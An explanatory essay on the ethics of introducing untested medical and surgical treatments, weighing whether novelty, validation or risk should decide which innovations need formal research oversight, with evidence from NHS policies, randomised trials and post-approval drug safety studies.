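Some philosophers and sociologists describe the first years of any widely used technology as an experiment on society. Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer made this argument in *Society as a Laboratory* (1994). Researchers can test a reactor component or a pesticide under controlled conditions, but they can't reproduce a whole power industry or a national food supply. They can learn some of what they need to know only after people start using the technology, and those people may not realise they are taking part in a test.

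In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to readily assess its risks and benefits from that experience. The definition doesn't depend on how original the technology is. A familiar device can be experimental in a new setting, and an invention stops being experimental once people have used it long enough to know what it does.

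The Belmont Report defines research by its purpose, so a company that sells a product without trying to learn anything is not doing research. For van de Poel, its customers are still in an experiment, and a badly run one if nobody records the results. To run such an experiment responsibly, he argues, the people in charge should, among other things, monitor the effects, contain the risks as far as they reasonably can, increase the scale deliberately, and be willing and able to stop. He also wants the people affected to be informed and have a say, and a democratically legitimate body to approve the experiment. This approval replaces individual consent, which is impossible to get from everyone who lives near a reactor.

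These conditions suit interventions whose risks only become clear in use, but they are less helpful for deciding which interventions need them. Van de Poel doesn't say how many users or years of experience are enough, and the answer must depend on the harm in question. Ten thousand patient-years might be plenty for judging how often a knee implant causes infection but useless for judging whether it wears out after 20 years.

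### Does scale make an intervention newer?

In most cases, exposing more people only increases the harm a wrong decision would do. In the earlier example of an operation equally likely to harm 1% or 9% of patients, learning the true rate prevented an average of 20 complications per 1,000 later patients. That comes to one complication if 50 people will have the operation and 20,000 if a million will. The operation is equally new in both cases, and surgeons know equally little about it.

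Exposure can't be the only criterion, though, because studying a risk that doctors already know well prevents no harm, however many people will have the treatment. Millions of people take aspirin, but that alone is no reason to run another trial of it. The answer to an open question is worth more when more people will have the treatment, so a committee can use exposure to decide which questions to study first and how large a study is worth paying for.

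Sometimes, however, the risk to each patient changes as more people have an operation. The first patients are often carefully selected, and their surgeon is often the person who knows the technique best. Later patients may be older or have milder disease, and later surgeons may be beginners, as many were with keyhole gallbladder removal. The early results are then no longer a reliable guide to the operation's risks.

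Other effects appear only when many people use an intervention. A trial of a new antibiotic in 200 patients can show whether it cures their infections, but little about resistance, which depends on how much of the drug a whole population takes. People who never took the antibiotic can then catch an infection that it no longer cures. For such harms, going from 200 patients to 20 million does create a new and unknown risk, even if the drug, the dose and the disease stay the same.

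## The view that novelty is the wrong test

A treatment can stay in use for decades without anyone finding out whether it works. Doctors introduced routine episiotomy, a cut in the perineum to help deliver a baby, in the first half of the twentieth century. By 2009 it was no longer new, but doctors still lacked good evidence that routine use helped. A committee that reviewed only new procedures would have ignored it for most of that time.

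Some ethicists think novelty is the wrong test. One group would ask whether anyone has tested a treatment properly, however old it is. Another would restrict nearly all untested treatments to research. Jake Earl would require doctors to justify not doing research, regardless of how new the treatment is.

### Untested treatments, new and old

Robert Levine, the physician who advised the Commission, thought it had described the problem badly. In *Clarifying the Concepts of Research Ethics*, Levine (1979) placed innovative treatments in a class he called "nonvalidated practices" and wrote that "novelty is not the attribute that defines this class of practices". Doctors use these procedures to benefit the patient, but nobody has tested them often enough or well enough to give a reasonable expectation of success.

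Beauchamp and Saghai report that the commissioners, too, were alarmed by how much ordinary care rested on treatments that nobody had tested properly, including drugs that doctors prescribed for conditions other than the ones they had been tested for.

Under Levine's criterion, a committee does not have to judge how far a procedure departs from standard practice. It checks which studies exist and keeps a treatment on its list until someone has done the right studies. Stents for stable angina would have stayed on the list long after they stopped being new.

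But the list would be very long, and the committee would have to decide when a treatment could come off it. The commissioners never settled what validates a treatment, and disagreed about whether only rigorous trials could. "Tested sufficiently well" is therefore as undefined a threshold as "radically new". It is easier to work with, though, because two reviewers who disagree about it can at least argue about the number of patients, the comparison group and the length of follow-up.

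### Why Mastroleo and Holzer keep novelty

Mastroleo and Holzer agree with Levine that validation matters, but they think he was wrong to leave novelty out. They define innovative practice as the first or recent use of an intervention that makes a significant change, lacks enough evidence for regular care, and aims mainly to benefit the individual patient. Many new treatments are untested, but so are many old ones, and some new treatments have been tested. Mastroleo and Holzer therefore classify treatments by both novelty and validation.

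| | New | Long-standing |
|---|---|---|
| **Not validated** | Cord blood transplant for Fanconi's anaemia, 1988 | Routine episiotomy, as of 2009 |
| **Validated** | Imatinib for chronic myeloid leukaemia, early 2000s | Amoxicillin for infections |

Only the top left cell is innovative practice. The patient in that example was Matthew Farrow, a five-year-old with an inherited disease and no reasonable alternative treatment. Based on animal studies and other evidence, doctors gave him blood from his baby sister's umbilical cord, and the transplant worked. Imatinib was just as new when it reached ordinary patients, but investigators had already tested it in a series of trials.

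Mastroleo and Holzer's main complaint is that Levine's definition would make routine episiotomy an innovation. This is easy to answer, because Levine wanted to drop the word "innovation" and meant his class to include old treatments. Mastroleo and Holzer's practical argument, that new and old treatments raise different problems, is better. With a new untested treatment, a committee has to decide whether patients should have it at all and when to start a study. Many patients are already receiving an old one, so the problem is to collect the missing evidence or persuade doctors to stop. Episiotomy is an awkward example of a treatment with missing evidence, since by 2009 there was sound evidence against its routine use. Long-standing off-label prescriptions, which they also mention, are a better example.

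None of this shows that untested new treatments need study more than untested old ones. An old treatment may reach far more people, so finding out whether it works may matter more. Novelty matters more for what kind of study is possible. Few doctors are attached to a new treatment, so doctors may still be willing to randomise patients. An old treatment has years of records that investigators can search.

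Novelty also matters a little in the bottom row. Imatinib had passed its trials by the early 2000s, but doctors knew more about the rare harms of amoxicillin, which they had prescribed for decades.

The classification also depends on thresholds, and Mastroleo and Holzer decline to say how many uses make a treatment long-standing. They also point out that a treatment is always validated for a particular purpose. In 2000 the parents of Molly Nash, a girl with Fanconi's anaemia, used IVF and embryo testing to have a baby who could donate cord blood to her. Each of the three procedures had enough evidence for its usual purpose, but insurers regarded the combination as experimental and would not pay.

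How much evidence is enough also depends on the patient's alternatives. For patients with no other options, Mastroleo and Holzer describe a second, lower standard, and writers disagree about where to set it. Some want at least a successful phase I trial, the first test of a drug in people. Others would sometimes accept a reasonable scientific rationale and some relevant evidence. "Sufficient evidence" therefore refers to at least two thresholds, and setting each one requires a value judgement as well as a reading of the studies.

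### Learning from all care

In 2013 Ruth Faden and colleagues went further than Levine in their ethical framework for a "learning health care system", in which hospitals and doctors continually collect information about the care they give and use it to improve that care. As Mastroleo and Holzer quote them, Faden and colleagues want hospitals to study the effects of innovations and of older practices that nobody has rigorously evaluated. The studies would look at clinical outcomes, value for money, patients' experience and differences between social groups. Oversight would no longer depend on whether an activity counted as research or practice.

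People who hold this view don't want to send all of this learning to research ethics boards. The amount of oversight would depend on the activity, and many activities carry hardly any risk. Earl, who supports required learning, gives the example of a clinician who shares anonymous results from an innovative treatment. Sharing them often adds no risk for patients and doesn't burden their choices, so he sees no need for a review board or research consent.

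Many hospitals already work partly in this way. Lantos writes that the typical American physician now probably works for a corporation or health system that calls itself a learning health system and uses data, much as researchers do, to measure quality and standardise care. A hospital that records outcomes for every gallbladder removal can detect a rise in injuries without first deciding whether a surgeon's latest change is an innovation.

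Even without a novelty test, someone has to decide when routine records are not enough. Records could show an increase in bile duct injuries, which are conspicuous, but they could not easily have shown that stents failed to prevent heart attacks, because patients with stents differ in other ways from patients without them. A hospital can afford only a few randomised trials, so someone has to choose which questions justify one. That choice depends on how uncertain the answer is, how much harm is possible and how many patients are affected. The risk and exposure criteria are based on the same considerations.

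### Keeping untested treatments inside research

A stricter group would stop doctors from using most untested treatments as ordinary care. This idea predates the Belmont Report. According to Beauchamp and Saghai, Senator Edward Kennedy opened hearings in 1973 by proposing that doctors use medical innovations only after research had sufficiently validated them. He questioned a system in which the individual physician alone decided whether an experimental procedure was safe.

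Earl calls this the proscriptive approach. He attributes it to the surgeon Martin McKneally and the bioethicist Abdallah Daar, who wrote about new surgical technologies in 2003, and to Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu. Prasad and Cifu want large randomised trials with outcomes that matter to patients, and would make exceptions only when a patient's condition is exceedingly rare or dire. They base this on the duty to do no harm, because an untested treatment has a considerable chance of being useless or harmful. If it spreads before anyone finds out, the eventual reversal damages trust in medicine as well as patients' health.

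If untested treatments are allowed only in research, doctors cannot avoid review by calling them "therapy". Jay Katz, a witness at Kennedy's hearings, complained that investigators increasingly called their studies therapy because research guidelines did not apply to therapy.

Earl replies that doctors have a duty to help as well as a duty not to harm. If avoiding harm always came first, they couldn't offer any treatment with a serious risk, including most surgery. A rule that delays a good treatment can cause as many deaths as the spread of a bad one. He thinks that Prasad and Cifu would need clear evidence that allowing innovative practice does more harm than preventing it, and that nobody has such evidence. But nobody has shown the reverse either, which weakens his own position.

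In *Knowing One's Way Around*, an editorial on Earl's article, Agich argues that treating all innovation as research isn't feasible. Doctors adapt treatments to individual patients all the time. They also give proven treatments to people who would not have qualified for the trials, for example because they are older or have a second disease. Agich counts such uses as innovations too, and says they are ubiquitous. A hospital that required a protocol for each one would have to stop much of its work.

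The proscriptive approach therefore still needs a threshold to exempt small changes. A surgeon who uses a slightly different stitch is doing something that nobody has tested in a trial. Unless the rule covers her, someone has to decide which departures are large enough to fall under it. The exceptions also need limits. Reviewers must decide how rare a disease has to be, or how ill the patient, before a doctor may act outside a study.

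McKneally himself later described a more flexible system. Agich reports that McKneally and Sunit Das wrote in 2019 about a Toronto policy under which the surgeon-in-chief and an innovation committee, rather than a research ethics board, oversee new operations. Surgeons treat each case as a test that informs the next, and work towards a defined goal instead of following a fixed protocol.

### The Declaration of Helsinki

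The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki has set out ethical principles for research on people since 1964, and it also covers doctors who try unproven interventions on individual patients. In 2013 the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel proposed stricter wording, which Mastroleo and Holzer quote. His version would let a doctor use an unproven treatment if proven ones didn't exist or had failed, after taking expert advice and obtaining consent, but "only if it is undertaken as a research study". Any repeated use would also need the full protections that the Declaration gives research subjects.

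Doctors can't learn much from a study of a single patient. By the formula for uneventful cases, one patient without a complication rules out only complication rates above 95%. Emanuel's rule makes more sense if doctors at many hospitals follow a shared protocol, so that their single cases can be pooled. But someone has to write that protocol before the first patient arrives, which is hard when a doctor thinks of the treatment at the bedside.

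The World Medical Association did not go as far as Emanuel. Its *Declaration of Helsinki* (2024) allows a doctor to try an unproven intervention to restore a patient's health or relieve suffering if approved options are inadequate or ineffective and the patient can't join a clinical trial. The doctor must first seek expert advice, weigh the risks, burdens and benefits, and obtain informed consent. Doctors must also record and share data when appropriate, avoid compromising trials, and never use such treatments to get around the protections for research participants. Research on the intervention's safety and efficacy should follow.

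The paragraph avoids the Belmont Report's problem with "radically new", because the duty to do research applies to anything unproven, whether or not it is new. It still has the problem with "at an early stage", since "afterwards" could mean after one patient or after a thousand. It also fits desperate cases better than ordinary improvements. Open gallbladder surgery worked well, so a surgeon in the 1980s could hardly have justified trying the keyhole operation by calling open surgery inadequate. She would have needed either a study or an argument that the keyhole operation was not really unproven.

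### The arterial switch

Supporters of the proscriptive approach can say that it wouldn't block good treatments, because review boards would approve sound studies of them. Earl answers with the example of the arterial switch, in which surgeons move a baby's transposed heart arteries back to their normal places. For decades, while surgeons were still learning to do the operation well, it did worse than the alternatives. A trial in that period would have measured its results correctly but given what Earl calls a false negative.

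Suppose the standard operation kills 10% of babies. The new one kills 25% at first, but after 400 operations the rate falls to 5%. In an early trial with 200 babies in each group, about 50 would die after the new operation and 20 after the standard one. The investigators would reject the new operation, and for every 1,000 babies treated later, 50 more would die than if surgeons had mastered it.

The first 400 operations also cause 60 extra deaths, because 25% of the babies die instead of 10%. Surgeons have to use the operation on 1,200 later babies before it has saved as many lives as were lost. If they could not be sure that the results would improve, they would need to expect more later patients, and with only a one in ten chance of improvement they would need to expect 12,000.

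These numbers could easily justify persisting with the arterial switch. But the early babies do worse, on average, than they would have with the standard operation, and the benefit goes to later babies. That makes the switch a strange example of innovative practice, which is supposed to serve the patient who receives it. A doctor who accepts worse odds for this baby so that surgeons can help future babies faces the same ethical problem as a researcher, and the parents should know that. Surgeons might still have offered the operation in good faith if they expected a repair closer to normal anatomy to last longer, since early death rates would not show that advantage.

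### Patients who want an untested treatment

Earl's other argument against the proscriptive approach concerns autonomy, people's right to make their own decisions. A competent adult may understand the risks and uncertainties of an untested treatment and still want it, and her doctor may have plausible reasons to think it would help. Refusing her the treatment interferes with her choice. Earl accepts that such interference is sometimes justified, as when the FDA keeps untested drugs off the market to protect the general public. But he thinks a single doctor treating a single patient adds very little to the risk that a bad treatment will spread.

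He argues that the patient's claim gives doctors a similar one. He compares doctors to a financial adviser who has promised a client a list of investments that suit the client's values. If a colleague interfered with her work without good evidence that she would harm anyone, he would be treating her as incompetent. In his view, doctors who respect their patients' choices and don't exploit them deserve the same respect as the adviser.

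The argument about small contributions would also imply that a single sale of an untested drug is harmless, which a regulator could hardly accept. Each use of a useless treatment adds little to its spread, yet stents reached huge numbers of patients through individual decisions of this kind. Uncertainty also makes consent harder, as Earl acknowledges, and telling very ill patients that a treatment is innovative can give them unreasonable hope. His case is strongest for an informed adult with no good alternative, and it doesn't cover the arterial switch, because the patients were newborns.

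### Lotz's separate kind of research

Some surgical innovations happen too quickly for a protocol or a review. A surgeon finds something unexpected during an operation, tries a new technique, and sees that it works. Lotz (2013), in *Surgical innovation as sui generis surgical research*, argues that these innovations can greatly improve surgery but are too spontaneous to treat easily as research, with the usual duties to plan, monitor, report and publish. She proposes classing innovation in surgical technique as its own kind of research. Her stated aim is to get surgeons to share what they learn, so that current and future patients benefit.

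Lotz discusses an online registry where surgeons could report their innovations, and points to the aviation industry's anonymous incident reports as a model. Reporting would help with a timing problem that she takes from the health economist Martin Buxton. While few surgeons use a technique, a formal assessment is possible, but the technique may not be ready. Then use rises suddenly, after which a proper evaluation rarely succeeds. A registry would let other surgeons see the early results before use rises.

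Mastroleo and Holzer think a separate category would have less practical effect than calling innovation a form of practice, as much of the existing debate about regulation already does. Hospitals could also do as Faden and colleagues would, and require surgeons to report new techniques without calling them research. Lotz still needs to define innovation, because a surgeon can't know what to report until she decides whether her technique is new and whether it departs significantly from standard practice. Lotz says that both are hard to determine and leaves the task to other work.

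### How dual-deviation review works

Earl's own proposal, dual-deviation review, starts from two standards. Doctors should normally give the care that impartial experts would recommend on all the available evidence, and they should help improve medicine through research. A doctor who offers an untested treatment outside a study departs from both, and Earl wants the doctor to give reviewers convincing reasons for each departure before treating the patient. If the reasons are poor, the hospital or professional body withholds its support and protection. A doctor who goes ahead without approval may face an inquiry and penalties.

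Paul Marik's vitamin C treatment for sepsis shows how a review might go. For the first patient, reviewers would ask why he wanted to leave standard care. She was dying, standard therapies had failed, and early studies of vitamin C in sepsis gave some reason for hope. The reviewers would then ask why he was not doing research. Nobody had ever given the combination to a person, and she could not wait for a protocol. Both answers are convincing, so the reviewers would probably approve one use, with fuller consent than for ordinary care.

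Earl suggests a second review after a few patients. By then Marik had treated three, and all had done well. The reviewers could go through the reasons that Earl thinks may justify staying outside research:

- **The disease is too rare to study.** Marik's hospital gave the combination to 47 patients in seven months.
- **The treatment is still changing.** The hospital was ready to adopt it as its standard of care, which suggests that the recipe was settled.
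- **An ethics board would refuse a study.** Earlier trials of vitamin C in sepsis make this unlikely.
- **There is no money, or nobody to work with.** This might have been true, and the reviewers could have asked the hospital to help find funds and partners.

Three recoveries would not have persuaded a panel of impartial experts, who would probably have told the doctor to plan a trial before treating many more people. The hospital's decision to adopt the combination would have ended a patient cap but not the review, because Earl measures departures against the evidence rather than local custom.

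Once a trial is under way, reviewers must protect it. A doctor who wants to treat a patient outside the trial could reasonably say that the patient doesn't qualify or that taking part would be too great a burden. Earl also accepts a third possible reason, that treating the patient would not interfere with recruitment. Doctors at any hospital that isn't taking part could say this about almost every patient, so reviewers who gave it much weight would have done little to slow the spread of Marik's treatment.

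### Who judges the reasons

The bioethicist Eline Bunnik accepts that doctors who can run a robust trial should do so, but she would not make them seek permission for individual patients. *Let Us Not Take the Ethics Out of Innovative Practice* (Bunnik, 2019) describes the first human liver transplant, which Thomas Starzl performed in 1963 after practising on nearly 200 animals. The patient was a three-year-old boy who would have died soon without it. Starzl discussed the operation with a senior colleague before going ahead, and the boy died. Bunnik thinks such decisions are among the most demanding moral judgements a doctor makes. She thinks colleagues should advise, but that doctors who need a committee's approval may start to think about forms and signatures instead of whether they are doing the right thing.

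Her view depends on doctors who can see past their own hopes for a treatment. Paolo Macchiarini's operations are a warning against relying too much on that ability or on committees. Agich reports that seven of the eight patients who received Macchiarini's engineered windpipes died, and that several institutions failed to oversee the star surgeon. Requiring him to give reasons in advance would have helped only if someone had been willing to reject them.

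Sarah Haines, Michael Savic and Adrian Carter, critics at Monash University, ask how reviewers are supposed to manage unknown risks with little good evidence, who would handle conflicts of interest, and who would be liable for unexpected harm. Earl leaves the choice of reviewing body open. According to commentators whom Agich cites, the FDA's expanded access programme, which lets some patients have unapproved treatments outside trials, already meets Earl's standard. Right-to-try laws, which allow something similar without third-party review, do not meet it.

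Earl has thus replaced one large judgement with several smaller ones. His list includes diseases that occur "sufficiently infrequently" and treatments at a relatively "early" stage, and reviewers would have to decide what those words mean. He agrees that the outcome shouldn't depend on the reviewers' personal views, and he wants guidelines. Doctors also have to judge when to ask for a review, because they must first recognise that they are departing from expert opinion. Where experts can't agree on the best treatment, Earl accepts any option they support, so a surgeon choosing among accepted hernia repairs needs no approval. But if she modifies one, she has to judge for herself whether the experts would still support it.

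## How consistently the criteria are applied, and whether novelty predicts harm

Every criterion requires some judgment, so two hospitals could adopt the same one and still classify the same operation differently. A comparison of written policies on new operations from many British hospitals shows how much their criteria differ. More fundamentally, if new treatments are no more harmful than old ones, a committee that studies only new treatments may be studying the wrong ones.

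### NHS policies on new operations

A surgeon in Britain who wants to try a new operation may need permission from either a committee at her hospital or a research ethics committee, the British counterpart of an American review board. The hospital committee can approve the operation as care, and the research ethics committee can approve it as part of a study. A study comes with rules on consent and on reporting harms, but it is less clear what standards apply when the hospital committee approves an operation.

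Cousins, Richards and colleagues (2022), in *Healthcare organization policy recommendations for the governance of surgical innovation*, examined which operations hospitals send to which committee. They asked 157 NHS organisations in England and Wales for their policies and obtained 113 usable ones. Twenty organisations said they had no policy.

Almost all the policies (109) had rules on when a surgeon needed local approval, but only 34 had rules on when to get approval from a research ethics committee. The most common reasons for requiring local approval were that a procedure was new to the hospital (69 policies) or to the clinician (67). Those rules are a sensible way to identify inexperienced teams but are less useful for identifying untested operations. Only 36 policies required any evidence that a procedure worked.

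In three situations, some hospitals required local approval and others recommended applying to a research ethics committee:

| Situation | Policies requiring local approval | Policies recommending research ethics approval |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has used the procedure anywhere | 6 | 7 |
| The outcomes are uncertain or changed | 28 | 5 |
| Staff need additional training | 26 | 2 |

An operation that nobody has ever performed is about as clear a case of "radically new" as a committee will see, yet the 13 policies that mention it are split almost evenly. Two of these policies picked at random would have a 54% chance of disagreeing, compared with 50% if hospitals decided by tossing a coin.

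The other 100 policies had no specific rule for a procedure's first use anywhere. In most of those hospitals the local committee would probably have handled a first use, because a procedure that is new to the world is also new to the hospital. Some policies would have prevented this by letting the local committee consider only procedures that were established or had evidence behind them, but none of those policies defined "established".

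The policies agreed more about uncertain outcomes. Of the 31 that mentioned the problem, 26 relied on the local committee alone and two recommended both kinds of approval. However, an unknown risk is the best reason for a formal study, so hospitals can agree with one another and still apply the risk criterion badly.

Forty-two policies also required local committees to review major modifications to a technique, 20 required review of procedures used for a new condition, and five required review of procedures used in a new part of the body. Only nine policies gave examples of a major modification. Only one hospital treated a change in the procedure as a reason for research ethics approval, and only if the change involved gene therapy. Cousins and colleagues sorted the rules into six main themes, none of which was the number of patients who might have the operation. Ten policies did require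 local approval for procedures that would cost the hospital money.

Four hospital policies required research ethics approval for procedures that were "original", "completely new" or "experimental", without defining any of these words. Only two indicated what would count as insufficient evidence, such as the lack of a peer-reviewed publication describing the procedure's use elsewhere. The Belmont Report had left the same gap nearly 40 years earlier.

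Fifteen policies avoided the problem by relying on the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues national guidance on treatments. If NICE had classed a procedure as "research only", these hospitals would send the surgeon to a research ethics committee. A national list helps hospitals decide consistently because they can all look up the same answer, but NICE has to know about a procedure before it can list it. Cousins and colleagues note that nobody knows how often innovators notify NICE, and that hospitals don't have to follow its guidance.

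The study covers hospitals' written policies, which may differ from their practice. Fifty of the policies were past their review date when the researchers received them. Local approval also doesn't rule out a formal study, because a committee can still ask the surgeon to collect data. Cousins and colleagues cite a little evidence about practice, from systematic reviews of three new techniques: a keyhole method of removing part of the liver, a magnetic device for acid reflux, and a combined method of removing bowel polyps. Depending on the technique, between 25% and 67% of the studies without a comparison group reported research ethics approval. These figures cover only cases that surgeons chose to publish.

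Cousins and colleagues want local committees to approve only procedures with published evidence of safety and efficacy. First uses would then go to a research ethics committee, but hospitals would still have to agree on how much evidence is enough. Two patient representatives who commented on the proposals welcomed a common standard but worried that extra applications would discourage surgeons. Cousins and colleagues accept that the process for small early studies needs to be more efficient.

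### How doctors define innovation

A hospital's policy on innovation has no effect if surgeons don't realise that it applies to their operations. In 2005, Reitsma and Moreno published a survey of how American surgeons defined innovation and what they thought of it. Rogers, Lotz and colleagues interviewed 18 Australian surgeons for *Identifying surgical innovation* (2014) and found no uniform view of innovation. The surgeons could name features that separate an innovation from an ordinary variation, but they did not agree on how innovation differs from research.

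*A Multidisciplinary Model for the Governance of Clinical Innovation* covers 31 Australian doctors who worked in surgery, reproductive medicine or cancer care. Most defined innovation by novelty and benefit to patients, and some said a new idea had to work before it counted as an innovation. A committee can't use that definition to decide what to study, because it would need the study's results first.

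A few doctors rejected newness as the test because they found "new" hard to define and thought the word encouraged people to assume that newer treatments are better. Some of the cancer specialists equated innovation with research, such as clinical trials, while others said it was part of everyday care. These doctors would give different answers if a hospital asked them to report their innovations.

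They also disagreed about off-label prescribing, in which a doctor uses an approved drug for a condition or patient group that the approval doesn't cover. Many gave it as an example of innovation. Others thought it was too common to count, and one surgeon mentioned mirabegron, which doctors often prescribe off-label for children's bladder problems. The first group was in effect judging by whether regulators had approved the use, and the second by whether it was unusual. Mastroleo and Holzer separate these criteria by classifying treatments by both validation and novelty.

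Doctors may agree less than the interviews suggest. The interviewers began by reading out their own definition of innovation, which mentioned both novelty and lack of evidence. They had also looked for doctors interested in innovation, partly through newspaper articles and web searches for "innovative surgeons", so the views of doctors who seldom try anything new may be missing.

Asking doctors to define innovation also doesn't show whether they would identify the same operations as innovative. Two surgeons might agree on the operations despite using different definitions, or disagree even though they share one. A better test is to have several people assess the same operations and compare their answers, as the Macquarie team planned to do in the trial of its checklist.

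Even then, some of the agreement would be due to chance. Suppose two people each flag 30 of the same 100 operations at random. On average they would both flag nine and both pass 49, so they would agree on 58. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people actually agreed on 80 of the 100 operations, kappa would be (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. This is only about half of the possible improvement over chance. A hospital that relied on one person's answers would miss some operations that a colleague would have reported.

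### New treatments in randomised trials

If newness predicted harm, new treatments should do worse than established ones in trials that compare the two. Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*, tested this with 743 trials, mostly of cancer treatments, involving 297,744 patients. They used only complete series of publicly funded trials, including any unpublished ones, because trials with disappointing results are less likely to appear in journals.

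On average, the new treatments did slightly better than the established ones, reducing the odds or rate of the main bad outcome by about 9% and the death rate by about 5%. If 20 of every 100 patients would have died on the established treatment, about 19 would die on the new one.

Individual results varied widely around that average. Slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones and slightly fewer did worse, with few large differences in either direction. This pattern had not changed in about half a century. Knowing that a treatment was new would have predicted whether it did better or worse only a little more accurately than tossing a coin.

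Djulbegovic and colleagues think we should expect this if investigators randomise patients only when they are uncertain which treatment is better. A treatment that had looked terrible in early patients would rarely reach these trials. The new treatments had therefore passed earlier screening, which a surgeon's first attempt at an operation has not, so the trials can't show that trying an untested treatment in ordinary care is about as safe as using the standard one.

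The result also depends on the stage of testing at which researchers start counting. Earl cites an estimate that only 10–15% of trials of new drugs demonstrate a therapeutic benefit, despite the earlier laboratory work. This estimate is compatible with the Cochrane result because many drugs fail before anyone compares them with an established treatment in a large trial.

An earlier analysis of published trials by Djulbegovic and others also found a difference by funding source: 74% of commercially funded trials favoured the new treatment, compared with 56% of those with public or charitable funding. Companies may choose more promising treatments to test, but they may also choose weaker comparisons or leave bad results unpublished. The 743 trials are also less than 1% of all randomised trials.

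The researchers didn't measure how new the treatments were, which is the biggest limitation for the question of radical newness. A slightly different dose of chemotherapy and the first drug of its kind could both count as new. They also compared survival and the outcome each trial was designed to measure, which for many treatments leaves out side effects. Their results are therefore good evidence against assuming that new treatments work less well, but weak evidence about whether the most radical ones are more dangerous.

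They do support formal study, though. If experts can't predict which treatment will turn out better even after years of preliminary work, one surgeon's confidence in her new technique is a poor substitute for a comparison.

### Safety problems after approval

Most new drugs reach the market with little information about rare or delayed harms. MDedge reports that most of the main trials behind FDA approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

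Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 novel drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports that 32% of them later had a significant safety event, over a median of 11.7 years. There were 123 events in all:

- 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on an American drug label
- 59 safety communications from the FDA
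- three withdrawals from the market

Half of the affected drugs had their first safety event within about four years of approval, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017).

Most of these problems didn't end a drug's use. In Canada, regulators approved 528 new active substances between 1990 and 2009, and *How safe are new drugs?* reports that 22 of them (4.2%) later left the market, 19 for safety reasons. A committee that expected every new drug to cause serious harm would usually be wrong, but doctors can't assume that all the important harms were found before approval.

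Every drug in the American and Canadian studies was new, so neither study can show that new drugs are more dangerous than old ones. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* claims only that new risks are more likely to be observed in newer drugs. This can be true even if newer drugs are no more harmful. Suppose a 30-year-old drug and a one-year-old drug each cause a serious reaction in one patient in 10,000, and the old drug's label already warns of it. Over the next decade, the newer drug may gain the same warning while the old one gains none.

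The difference still matters to patients. A doctor can warn someone taking the old drug about the reaction, watch for it, and avoid the drug in people at special risk, but she can't do this for a reaction nobody has discovered. Newness therefore seems to predict doctors' ignorance about a treatment better than it predicts how much harm the treatment does. A formal study can reduce that ignorance, which supports using newness as a rough sign that a treatment needs one.

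A drug's harms can remain unknown for years after launch. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* covers drugs that companies or regulators took off the market. Among those launched after 1960, the median time from launch was four years to the first reported adverse reaction and ten years to the first withdrawal. A committee that stopped treating a drug as new after two years would have done so before most of these reactions were first reported.

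The study also found shorter delays for more recent drugs. Better monitoring may be part of the reason, but the way the researchers chose the drugs would produce a similar trend by itself. A drug launched shortly before the study could be on the list only if it was withdrawn quickly, whereas one launched in 1965 could have been withdrawn after 40 years.

### Does a familiar mechanism help?

Studies of drug labels give some support to the mechanism and precedent criteria. *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings* reports that drugs with the same mechanism tend to have similar boxed warnings, so an older drug's record can help doctors predict the effects of a newer one with the same mechanism. The paper also reports harms specific to one drug in a class, which is consistent with the fatal Rennes trial of a drug with a familiar target.

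Drugs that the FDA approves early also seem to have more safety problems later. Downing and colleagues found more safety events among drugs given accelerated approval, which lets drugs for serious diseases reach patients before investigators have confirmed the clinical benefit. They also found more among biologics, psychiatric drugs and drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, a study of drugs for rare diseases, likewise found more safety events after faster approval.

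These findings could support two criteria. Drugs with accelerated approval often have less evidence behind them, which would support the risk criterion. Many are also new in kind. In *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, 22 of the 52 cancer drugs (42%) were the first in their class. The patients are also often very ill, so they may have more side effects than other patients. A simple comparison can't separate these explanations.

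Such figures depend heavily on what researchers count. The same cancer study found a later safety action for 69% of its drugs, compared with 32% in Downing's study, but most of the actions it counted were new warnings and precautions, which Downing and colleagues didn't include. If we count only boxed warnings, safety communications and withdrawals, at most 12 of the 52 cancer drugs (23%) were affected. The cancer drugs are also more recent, so doctors have had less time to discover their harms.

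Researchers could test whether radical novelty itself predicts harm by comparing first-in-class drugs with later drugs from the same classes. They would need to follow both groups for the same number of years after launch and allow for differences in the number of users and the evidence at approval. They would also have to read the original labels. If the first drug in a class turns out to damage the liver, the second may carry a liver warning at launch. Counting only warnings added after launch would then make the second drug look safer even if it caused just as much liver damage.

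For medical devices, a poor precedent or missing evidence may be a better warning sign than newness. Recalls were more common among devices descended from recalled predicates and among AI devices with no reported clinical validation.

### The share of failures and their size

Old treatments also fail when researchers test them. Prasad and Cifu estimate that 35% of standard practices are useless or harmful, based on a British Medical Journal project called Clinical Evidence and their own review of trials in the New England Journal of Medicine. Earl reports that they estimate 55% of standard practices are beneficial and expect 35–40% of innovations to fail.

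The estimate covers treatments that doctors already used, so it is better evidence against trusting old treatments than against trying new ones. If over a third of standard practices don't work, a committee that reviews only new treatments will miss many ineffective ones. The failure rate for innovations is harder to infer, but it could easily be higher, because they haven't been through the selection that made other treatments standard. The estimate may be too high, though, if researchers are more likely to retest practices they already doubt.

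Earl replied that the size of the harms and benefits matters more than the share of failures. Suppose 65 out of 100 innovations succeed and each saves ten lives, for a total of 650. If each of the 35 failures causes five deaths, the innovations save 475 lives overall. If each failure causes 50 deaths, the innovations cause a net loss of 1,100 lives, even though the failure rate is still 35%.

He is right, and his point applies equally to the reassuring result from the randomised trials. Knowing that new treatments do better slightly more than half the time would badly mislead a committee if a few of those that did worse were catastrophic. The trials contained few large differences, but they would not include a drug that had injured its first volunteers. To find out whether radically new treatments are more dangerous, researchers have to measure how many people the treatments harm and how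 badly, as well as how often they fail.

To settle Earl's disagreement with Prasad and Cifu, someone would have to add up the effects of innovations that doctors introduced outside research, including the ones that fell out of use unnoticed.

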